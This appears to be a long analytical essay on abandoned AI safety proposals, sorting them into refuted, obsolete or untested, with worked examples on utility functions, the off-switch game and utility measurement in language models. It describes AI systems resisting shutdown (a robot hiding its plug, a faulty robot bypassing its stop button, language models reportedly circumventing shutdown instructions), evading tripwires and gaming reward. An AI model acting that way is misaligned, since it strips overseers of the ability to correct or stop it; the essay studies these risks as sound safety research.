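# Refuted, obsolete or untested: classifying abandoned AI safety proposals after the turn to deep learning

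## The early proposals, the agents they assumed, and what was built instead

Researchers in AI safety study how to build advanced AI systems that do what people intend, and how people can correct or stop these systems when they don't. Between about 2000 and 2018 they put forward many proposals, which were designs or methods claimed to give an AI system a stated safety property under stated conditions. Advanced AI did not exist yet, so the researchers had to make assumptions about how it would work. Most of them assumed an agent that scores outcomes and acts to get the highest score it can expect. Companies then built large neural networks whose behaviour comes from training, and researchers dropped most of the proposals. The fact that a proposal was dropped sometimes shows that it was flawed, but not always.

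### The expected-utility agent

An expected-utility agent has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome under each action. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. Then it takes the action with the largest sum.

A delivery robot has one parcel and two routes. The short corridor gets the parcel there on time unless the far door is locked, in which case the parcel never arrives. The long corridor always gets it there, but late. The robot's utility function assigns 10 to a delivery on time, 6 to a late one and 0 to none. If the robot puts the probability of a locked door at 0.3, the short corridor has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the long one 6, so the robot takes the short corridor. At a probability of 0.5, the expected utilities are 5 and 6, so it takes the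 long one. The choice depends only on these probabilities and utilities, so if the designers forgot to assign a utility to knocking over a child in the corridor, that risk has no effect on which route the robot takes.

Much of the appeal of this picture comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It assumes four conditions on an agent's preferences: the agent can compare any two options, its preferences never run in a circle, a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference, and mixing the same third gamble into two others never changes which of the two it prefers. If an agent meets all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. An observer could write this function down even if the agent contains nothing like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's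 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but one that faces serious challenges, such as risk-averse agents and goods that cannot be measured on a common scale.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) used this piece of economics to predict how machines would behave. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk transcript, summarizes the argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Rivals can profit from such flaws, so markets gradually remove them, and natural selection does something similar, but both act only on flaws that a competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that could inspect and rewrite its own code would, he argued, look for every flaw that anyone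 might ever exploit. In the limit, it would behave as an expected-utility agent. It would also write its utility function explicitly and protect it from change, because its later versions will modify themselves too and, judged by its present goals, should keep those goals.

Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, and I use invented numbers here to illustrate his reasoning. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it goes on to win. It expects 100 wins if it stays on and none if an operator unplugs it, which has a probability of 0.5, so leaving the plug alone gives an expected 50 wins. Hiding the plug would take time in which it could have won ten games, but would cut the probability of being unplugged to 0.1, giving an expected 0.9 × 90 = 81 wins. The robot therefore hides the plug, although nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Similar calculations favour acquiring computers,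 energy and money. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them, and he held that they would appear whether engineers built the system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

The theorem does not establish that last claim. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, notes that agents who violate the conditions can be exploited, but that it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found the arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to supply formal models. Humans are also a difficult case for the claim. As Burden et al. (2023) note in their history of the field in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, people do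 not obviously maximise anything, although they are the most generally intelligent agents known.

Many authors started from the model partly because AI researchers at large were doing the same. Burden et al. describe safety research's turn to decision theory after 2000 as mirroring the wider discipline. There was also no advanced system to study. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to study problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. They compared their task to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of a full search it would be hard to explain why a practical chess program deserves confidence. An idealised agent was meant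 to play the same role for general intelligence.

### The families of proposal

Two surveys map what the authors came up with. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, divide the field into proposals for society (regulation, bans, uploading human minds), constraints on an AI from outside, and designs that are safe from within. AGI here is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, go through the technical ideas problem by problem. Leaving the societal proposals aside, the main families are these:

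- Confinement, or "boxing", keeps a system in an isolated environment and limits what it can exchange with the world outside.
- An oracle is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions.
- Tripwires catch or stop a system that begins to misbehave, for example by leaving a tempting resource in a place where it has no permission to go.
- Enforcement gives other AI systems the job of guard, in one version through a chain in which each system checks a slightly more capable one.
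- Top-down ethics builds a moral theory or a list of rules, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, into the system.
- Value learning has the system work out the right utility function from evidence about people, or, in the "coherent extrapolated volition" of MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, from what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.
- Reward learning from ratings has people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and fits a reward function to their choices.
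- Corrigibility designs aim at an agent that tolerates or assists correction and shutdown, for instance through utility indifference, an adjustment that makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the shutdown happens.
- Mild optimisation stops an agent from pushing its goal to extremes, either by having it choose at random among fairly good actions (quantilization) or by penalising large effects on the world.
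- Human-like designs copy the brain, or the way people acquire morals, in the hope that human values will come along with the architecture.

These families depended on the expected-utility agent to different degrees. Utility indifference requires a utility function to adjust, but boxing applies to almost anything that runs on a computer. Everitt and colleagues observe that essentially any type of AGI can be turned into an oracle by restricting how it interacts with the world. A few authors had learning systems in mind from the start. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe proposals for neural networks that would learn moral principles too complex to state as rules, and one for competing machines among which evolution would favour traits such as honesty.

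### What companies built

The turn to deep learning dates from 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, a decades-old idea. Burden et al. list the results as image recognition, human-level play on most Atari games, and victory over a world champion at Go. For some years these systems still largely resembled the agent of the theory, since a network that plays a game has a score to increase. In May 2018 Everitt and colleagues called reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) the most promising framework for AGI. But the systems that turned out to be general were language models, which developers make in a different way.

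Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and run a very large amount of text through it. At each point the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. A training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After enough text the network has learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, but it only continues text. If someone types in a question at this stage, the network may produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common in the text it was trained on.

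Fine-tuning turns this network into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then people, or another AI model with written guidelines, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict those marks, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. This is reward learning from ratings, applied to answers instead of video clips, so one of the early families of proposals is now part of the product. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on mathematical problems and programming tasks whose results a computer can check. This training makes the sequences of steps that ended in success more likely.

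The last addition is tools. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as to run code or search the web, an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Repeating this many times lets a model work through a long task more or less by itself.

A language model lacks several parts that a designer in 2010 would have expected. It has no written utility function. The training program uses a score to adjust the weights, but the finished network contains no table of outcomes and their values that someone could read and edit. It also has no separate world model. One open problem in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda is how an agent meant to produce diamond could locate diamond, as an arrangement of atoms, inside its model of physics. This problem assumes that the goal and the model are separate, whereas a language model's knowledge of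 carbon lies in the same weights that produce its polite phrasing. Finally, engineers do not fix the system's goal when they switch it on. As Burden et al. explain, the user's prompt sets the task, so the same weights can add numbers in one session and write poetry in the next.

How much follows from these absences is open to dispute. Burden et al. point out that most machine-learning systems do learn to minimise an expected error, which is a kind of optimisation, and that nobody knows what the trained systems "are really doing under the hood". Omohundro allowed for goals that are at first implicit in an algorithm and that the system makes explicit only later, so the lack of a utility function in today's models is consistent with his account. But a safety method that works by editing the utility function cannot currently be applied to these models.

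### Dropped, and for what reason?

In 2018, after a workshop on AI safety, the machine learning researcher Jon Gauthier described this sort of mismatch as a "paradigmatic gap", in which methods that researchers develop for one kind of AI may not carry over to the kind that later becomes dangerous. He compared it to the problem of horses in cities. New York in the 1890s kept over a hundred thousand of them, and their manure and carcasses threatened public health. People set up services to cart the manure away and factories to turn the carcasses into glue. Electric trolleys and cars then replaced the horses, which ended the problem. Collisions with pedestrians remained a danger, but the remedies that work for cars, such as stop lights, look nothing like those for a runaway horse. So a change of technology can remove a problem, or leave it in place and make the old solution useless.

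Gauthier was writing about the deep-learning safety work of his own day, not about utility functions. He thought some of its assumptions, including reinforcement learning and the split between training and deployment, were likely to disappear within decades. Colleagues who read a draft replied that some research would transfer, and he agreed about the most philosophical parts. He also admitted that he had no good way to estimate the probability of such a shift, and a single story about horses is not enough to estimate it. The story is more useful as an illustration that obsolescence is not evidence of failure, since the car put the manure carts out of business without showing that they had failed to carry manure.

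The same distinction applies to safety proposals. A proposal is abandoned when neither its originators nor any visible group of successors still develops it as a route to safe advanced AI, whatever the reason. Occasionally the originator explains why. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed using reinforcement learning to give machines positive emotions towards people. He retracted the idea in 2012 because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy report, such a machine could maximise its reward by altering people to be maximally happy, even against their will. Often the reason is less clear. Burden et al. mention that Yudkowsky regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete, but "obsolete" could mean that he found mistakes in it or that he came to expect a different sort of AI.

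The three labels are more useful with narrow definitions. An abandoned proposal is refuted if a proof, counterexample or experiment has shown that it does not deliver its claimed property on its target system, the kind of AI system its authors designed it for. It is obsolete if it depends on a feature of the target system that is missing from the systems companies actually built. It is untested if nobody has refuted it or given it a trial that could have shown it to fail. Knowing that researchers dropped a proposal is not enough to classify it; one also has to know what its authors claimed and what anyone did to check.

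## What it takes to refute a safety proposal

Refuting a proposal requires a claim precise enough to be false. One way to get one is to write the proposal as a conditional: if the system is of kind K and conditions C hold, then design D gives it property P. For a simple tripwire, K might be a program that opens any file it finds useful, and C might be that the program cannot tell bait files from real ones. Design D scatters bait among the real files and adds an alarm that shuts the program down as soon as it opens a bait file. The promised property P is that the program never opens a real file.

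A critic can attack this in four ways. She can prove that D does not give P. Since the program cannot tell the files apart, its first pick may be a real one, however much bait the operators add. She can give a counterexample, a single case that meets K and C but lacks P. With one bait file, a hundred real ones and a program that picks at random, the first pick is a real file 100 times out of 101. She can run an experiment and watch the program copy real files. Or she can argue that C cannot hold in practice, for example because a capable program will notice that nobody edits the bait.

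A proof, a counterexample or a failed experiment refutes the conditional. An argument that C cannot hold shows that nobody will ever be able to apply the conditional, even if it is true. The tripwire would be worth another look if someone found a way to make bait that no program can recognise, but no engineering can save a disproved conditional.

Whether a proposal is refuted also depends on how strong its claim was. The proof above refutes the claim that the program will never open a real file before the alarm goes off. If the operators promise only that the alarm will go off first in 99 cases out of 100, they can keep that promise with 99 bait files for each real one, and the proof does not refute it.

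### When the test itself is in doubt

Experiments are the least conclusive of these attacks. If the program copies real files and the alarm stays silent, the operators can reply that somebody wired the alarm wrongly, or that a colleague left the list of bait files where the program could read it. The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. An experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is false.

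An excuse is better if it makes new predictions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished repairs that do this from repairs that only save a theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's theory, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, calculated its position, and in 1846 found Neptune close to it. When Mercury strayed as well, they proposed another unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. The operators' excuse about the leaked list makes a prediction they can test, since they can hide the list, run the program again and see whether the alarm goes off. They would predict nothing if they said only that something must have tipped the program off.

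Duhem's problem does not arise in the same way for proofs and counterexamples, which concern the model rather than an instrument. But a proposal's defender can still object that the critic modelled the wrong design, or a needlessly bad version of the right one. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made this objection for years before he retracted his proposal over a different fault.

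### What Hibbard conceded

In 2001, Hibbard proposed having machines learn to recognise happiness from "human facial expressions, human voices and human body language", then hard-wiring what they had learned as the values of much more intelligent machines. This amounts to the conditional claim that if a system is a superintelligent reinforcement learner and it recognises human happiness accurately, then rewarding it for human happiness makes its actions good for people.

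*Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an objection that Yudkowsky made on a mailing list in May 2003. He argued that a drug that causes euphoria would satisfy such an AI, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The system would appear to work until it had the physical power to replace people, and then it would do so. A 2006 draft chapter replaced the mannequins with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces, with which the AI might tile the galaxy.

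The mannequins and the smiley faces are objections to the recogniser, the part of the system that decides what counts as a happy human. The drug is a different objection. It isn't obviously about the recogniser, because a drugged person is a real person who really does look happy.

Hibbard replied mainly to the smiley-face example. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to the same list, Hibbard (2006) argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognition more accurate than a human's, which no smiley face would fool. He wrote that Yudkowsky was assuming a "poor implementation". He also asked for criticism of his newer 2004 version, in which the AI keeps updating its notion of happiness and the people it currently recognises confirm or correct that notion. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining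 an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

The accusation is weaker than it looks, because in the same reply Hibbard says that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means. If so, an AI could have excellent means but a motive that depends on a much cruder recogniser. It could then know the difference between a smiley and a face without caring about it.

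The complaint about implementation raises a version of Duhem's problem. In a later exchange in the thread *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky complained that one can always appeal to a "different implementation" that in some unspecified way lacks the problem. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on particular systems that fail trivially. Both had a point. One bad classifier does not refute a design that would work with a better one, but anyone defending the design on those grounds needs to explain how the better classifier would learn the right concept.

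Hibbard's concession, in September 2012, concerned a different problem. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) restated his idea in its 2008 form, which replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", and acknowledged that the AI would alter people to raise its own reward. Suppose the AI can earn 60 points by satisfying a person as she is, and 100 by first altering her so that almost anything satisfies her. It would alter her even if its recogniser worked perfectly.

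This counterexample is within Hibbard's own model. The property fails even with his accurate recogniser and reinforcement learner, so the 2001 proposal counts as refuted. The 2004 revision improves the recogniser, but this does not help, because an AI that alters people also alters those whose agreement is supposed to serve as a check on it.

But Hibbard conceded no more than that. He still held that the smiley-face claim was an error and called it moot, so it would be wrong to cite the 2012 note as an admission about smiley faces. He did not give up on machines learning human values either, and in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, he called the opposite view "overly pessimistic". He was persuaded by, or at least cited, a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. That is the kind of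 argument he had asked for in 2006. Yudkowsky's drug example from 2003 comes close to the same point, so it would be wrong to say that Hibbard's critics had missed it.

### The off-switch game

The critics of the off-switch game accept its mathematics, which makes it harder to say what, if anything, they have refuted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would leave its off switch alone. Its model is an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games a person and a robot share one utility function, but only the person knows it, and the robot has to learn about it from what she does.

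The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person. The robot does not know U, but it assigns probabilities to the possible values.

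If the robot acts, the expected value is E[U], the average of U under the robot's probabilities. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a rational person who knows U, she allows the action when U is not negative and switches the robot off otherwise, so the expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

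In a simple example, a robot can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a person who approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the person's decision reflects information it lacks. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would yield half the value of acting, which is 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the person with lightning, which can also shut a robot down but does so whether or not the robot was about to do harm.

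Real people fall somewhere between perfect rationality and random choice. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, for good and bad actions alike. She approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. This exceeds the 2 from acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is more confident, with probability 0.95 for the good outcome and 0.05 for the bad one, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10e, so deferring is worse than acting once e is above 0.05. When the stakes are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting defers as long as the person's error rate is lower than the robot's own probability of being wrong.

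Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not hide this dependence. Their own example is an autonomous car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the exact incentive to defer, the value of deferring minus the value of the next best option:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(override)

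Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead, and π′ is its slope. The first term therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overrode its best guess at random. Designers cannot simply increase the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows faster when it has more actions to choose from.

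"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges two limits. It leaves the case where the robot's model is wrong to future work. It also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, the value of the robot's action to the person. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

### What the critics showed

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a programming mistake can make a robot ignore an order to stop. In his example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ stands for a fact about the person's values and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the robot computes 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Whatever this robot learns about θ, it prefers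 the risky action to both the safe one and shutting down. In the 5% of games where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, it ignores the order to stop and people lose 50. These losses average 2.5 per game across all games, while the most people can gain in any game is 2.

The robot is uncertain about the person's values and aims to satisfy them, but it fails to defer because its uncertainty does not allow for the mistake. Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown order, which raised the average to 0.9. When he gave the robot a way around the button, the faulty version took it. A simple form of utility indifference did not reliably prevent this.

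Carey explains that none of this contradicts the theorem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a robot with correct beliefs and his robot has false ones. He writes that the theorems do apply if the designers have made no errors in the prior or the reward function, but objects that people want an off switch for when the designers have made such errors. He even thinks it "quite feasible" to describe, within the CIRL framework, a system with a small, verified shutdown module that it has no incentive to remove.

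MIRI's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that a robot has less reason to defer as it observes people and its uncertainty shrinks. If the robot in the earlier example watches people until it is 99.9% sure that the action is good, it defers only to someone who errs less than once in a thousand decisions. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to tile the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only about the colour, it has every reason to ask people about colours but none to ask whether they want paperclips.

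Defenders of assistance games answer that a robot that has learned what people want does not need correcting, and that if it has learned something else, the fault lies in its prior or its learning procedure, not in uncertainty itself. That seems right, but it concedes a lot, because an off switch that works only if the designers got the prior right offers no protection if they got it wrong. MIRI and Carey both make this objection.

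A correct goal is not enough either, because a robot with the right goal can still lack facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might choose something the person knows to be disastrous. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the robot and the person see different things, a rational robot always defers to a better-informed person and never to a worse-informed one. Trying to fix this by telling the person more or the robot less can backfire.

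The philosopher Sven Neth gives two further reasons why a robot might not defer. The first, from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025), is that the robot might not value learning. Free information provably never makes agents worse off in expectation if they maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their probabilities correctly. But agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information, because it may mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly.

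Neth's second reason applies even to an ideal expected-utility agent. An assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking an infallible Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she says yes nine times out of ten and then gains 45 on average. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. The threshold is low because a mistaken no forgoes an average gain of 45, while a correct no avoids an average loss of only 5.

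In such a case, Rob would still be glad to hear Alice's answer if he could ignore it. But deferring means doing what she says, which is different from learning what she thinks. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem about free information, they had in mind a rational person whose decision is a perfect signal.

One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, since Alice would probably be mistaken if she said no. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, and Neth sees no reason to think a correct prior over those preferences is easier to specify.

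Nobody has found a fault in the theorem, so it has not been refuted. The slogan that an AI will let people switch it off as long as it is uncertain about their preferences is false, but the toddler example in the original paper already shows that, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never defended the slogan without conditions. Neth's second reason is similar to their result about fallible people. He adds the argument about priors, which is most damaging to Russell's larger hope of "provably beneficial" AI, since a proof gives little assurance if nobody can tell whether its assumptions hold.

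The critics therefore narrowed the proposal's scope by attacking its conditions, but they did not show that those conditions cannot hold. Carey considers programming errors realistic and Neth considers misleading signals widespread. Both claims are plausible, but neither critic measured how often a real system would refuse to defer. Refuting the design itself would require a robot that disables its off switch despite having a sound prior and facing a person whose errors are rare enough, and the theorem rules that out.

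The defenders have made repairs of the kind Lakatos approved of. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the game with an irrational person who picks whatever is worst for her, which later authors found unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a robot that learns a person's utilities from the preferences she expresses. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if she is only boundedly rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what she wants. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the guarantee is weaker than the original, but it comes with a testable prediction. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, conclude that designers must give up models that output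 a single best estimate of human preferences, as standard neural networks do. The off-switch game is not abandoned in the sense defined earlier, because researchers are still extending it.

Benavoli and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several large language models, including GPT-5, sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish a task. This is not the failed experiment that critics of the off-switch game lack, because the game's conditional claim is about systems of kind K and these models are not of that kind. Nobody had built them to maximise a person's utility while unsure what it was, or to treat her shutdown instruction as evidence about it.

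## When a proposal is obsolete: the expected-utility agent that did not arrive

Early authors proved results about expected-utility agents, but companies went on to build something else. People often dismiss the old proposals for this reason, saying only that today's models have no utility function. That objection condenses an argument with several premises, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

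The delivery robot's designers, who forgot about children in the corridor, can fix the omission by adding a line to its utility function that assigns −1,000 to knocking over a child. If the short corridor carries a 2% risk of that, its expected utility falls by 20, from 7 to −13, and the robot takes the long corridor, which has an expected utility of 6. The fix works without retraining because the designers can read the function, change it, and count on the robot to act on whatever it contains.

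A design that relies on this kind of repair is obsolete if the following argument is sound:

1. The design works by reading or editing an explicit utility function.
2. The systems that companies now build contain no such function.
3. Nothing else in those systems can do the function's work in the design.
4. So nobody can apply the design to those systems.

The conclusion leaves open whether the design would work on the delivery robot.

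Premise 1 needs checking separately for each proposal. Authors often wrote about utility functions because everyone around them did, even when their idea didn't require one. A penalty for large side effects, for instance, can be subtracted from an agent's utility function or from the score that a training program uses to adjust a network. A tripwire never needed a utility function. The argument does not make either proposal obsolete.

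Premise 2 is fairly safe for a language model on its own. The nearest candidate for a utility function is a second network that developers use in fine-tuning, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. But that network is as hard to interpret as the model it helps to train, and the finished assistant normally doesn't use it when answering questions. Most of the dispute is about premise 3.

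### Utilities in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in 23 chat models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two events it would prefer. They asked each question twenty times, ten in each order, because some models tend to choose whichever option comes first. Then they searched for a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers.

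Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the kayak has an average utility of 1.0, a coffee mug has 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak in Φ(0.8), or about 79%, of trials. If no assignment of numbers comes close to the observed percentages, the model's answers do not fit a utility function.

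The utilities fitted the larger models' choices well. They predicted 92.0% of the GPT-4o choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held out from the fitting, against 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

An expected-utility agent must weigh risks correctly as well as rank outcomes that are certain consistently. The researchers offered models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

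Two further results bear directly on premise 3, one on reading utilities and the other on editing them. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the utilities from activity inside the network, more accurately in larger models. They also changed the utilities of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by fine-tuning it to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played citizens whose profiles came from US census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it had not seen in training.

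This is much less precise than adding a line to the robot's table. After the edit, the model's answers still differed from the target on almost one question in ten. On open questions, it chose its own top-ranked option only 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. A design such as utility indifference, which needs an agent to expect exactly the same utility from two events, cannot work with this much imprecision.

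It is also unclear what the fitted numbers measure. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's answers about lives saved in different countries that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they asked which state of the world the model would prefer, which can be read as asking which piece of news is more welcome. Someone can be gladder to hear of one recovery than of ten others without agreeing to let the ten die. The rankings stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. These checks rule out many accidents of wording, but the translated questions have the same ambiguity.

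Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the utilities affect anything besides the answers used to measure them. They first repeated the measurement on seven newer models and got an even better fit, with the utilities predicting 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Then they had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each would fund.

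If the utilities worked as motives, the models should have written better entries when the prize was an outcome they ranked high. Those entries won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since entries written with an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund, since their entries became worse when the prize was something generally harmful.

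This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as a general motive, though it covers only writing tasks and prizes that a model could easily take to be fictional. A utility function fitted to a different kind of choice may better describe how a model acts. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty describe their later actions substantially better than the preferences the models state. But the utility functions inferred this way are task-specific, as one would expect if the prompt supplies most of the goal.

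The utilities that researchers have found in language models are mostly descriptive, like a utility function that an economist fits to a shopper's receipts. That function can predict next week's basket quite well, but changing a number in it doesn't change what the shopper buys. Fine-tuning does change the model itself, and with it the fitted utilities, so premise 3 can be challenged. But nobody has yet shown an edit precise enough for the designs that need one.

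### Would more capable systems become the old agent?

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that language models are an intermediate stage. On this view, a system capable enough to pursue difficult goals in the real world will have to behave like an expected-utility agent, because any other behaviour wastes resources. Yudkowsky and others have defended this view with "coherence theorems", results that connect consistent choice with maximising expected utility.

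Much of the dispute concerns the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent prefers a week in Rome at a good hotel to the same week at a worse one, but has no preference between Kyoto and either Rome trip. It holds a ticket for the better Rome trip. Someone offers to swap it for Kyoto, and later to swap Kyoto for the worse Rome trip. The agent has no objection to either swap, so it may accept both and end up with a trip it likes less than the one it started with.

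The usual conclusion is that the agent should fill the gap in its preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that it can instead refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. Having given up the good hotel in Rome, it refuses the bad one. It still has no preference between Rome and Kyoto, so it has avoided exploitation without becoming an expected-utility maximiser. The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded in 2023 that the argument from exploitation fails.

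John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences often has something to gain by committing in advance to trades that would fill them. If so, the gaps may be unstable even where they are not irrational. Whether such agents lose their gaps over time depends on which commitments they can make, so a theorem about consistent choice does not settle the question.

A separate difficulty is that a system can very easily count as maximising some utility function. A rock maximises the function that assigns 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 against attempts to derive goal-seeking behaviour from coherence alone. Predicting danger requires the further assumption that the system's utility depends on distant outcomes and very little on how it reaches them. People often don't fit that description, since many pursue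 wealth for decades without considering whether enough money would justify a murder. Chess programs don't fit it either, since they play far better than any human but search only legal moves.

The defenders' best reason for the extra assumption is commercial. Customers want an agent that they can give an outcome and leave to choose the method, and such an agent has to keep finding new ways around obstacles. This seems right, but it only supports a prediction about behaviour. A system can act as though it maximised a utility function without containing one that an engineer could edit. Omohundro did predict that self-modifying machines would eventually write out their goals explicitly, and if they do, engineers could apply the old designs to those goals.

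### What reward leaves behind

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning need not produce the old expected-utility agent, because the explicit score used in training need not become the agent's goal. Suppose a training program gives a robot one point whenever it drops litter in a bin. The points strengthen whatever computations led to that action. The trained network may have learned to look for litter and carry it to the bin without learning anything about points. An agent that maximised reward would press a button that handed out free points, but this robot might roll past it.

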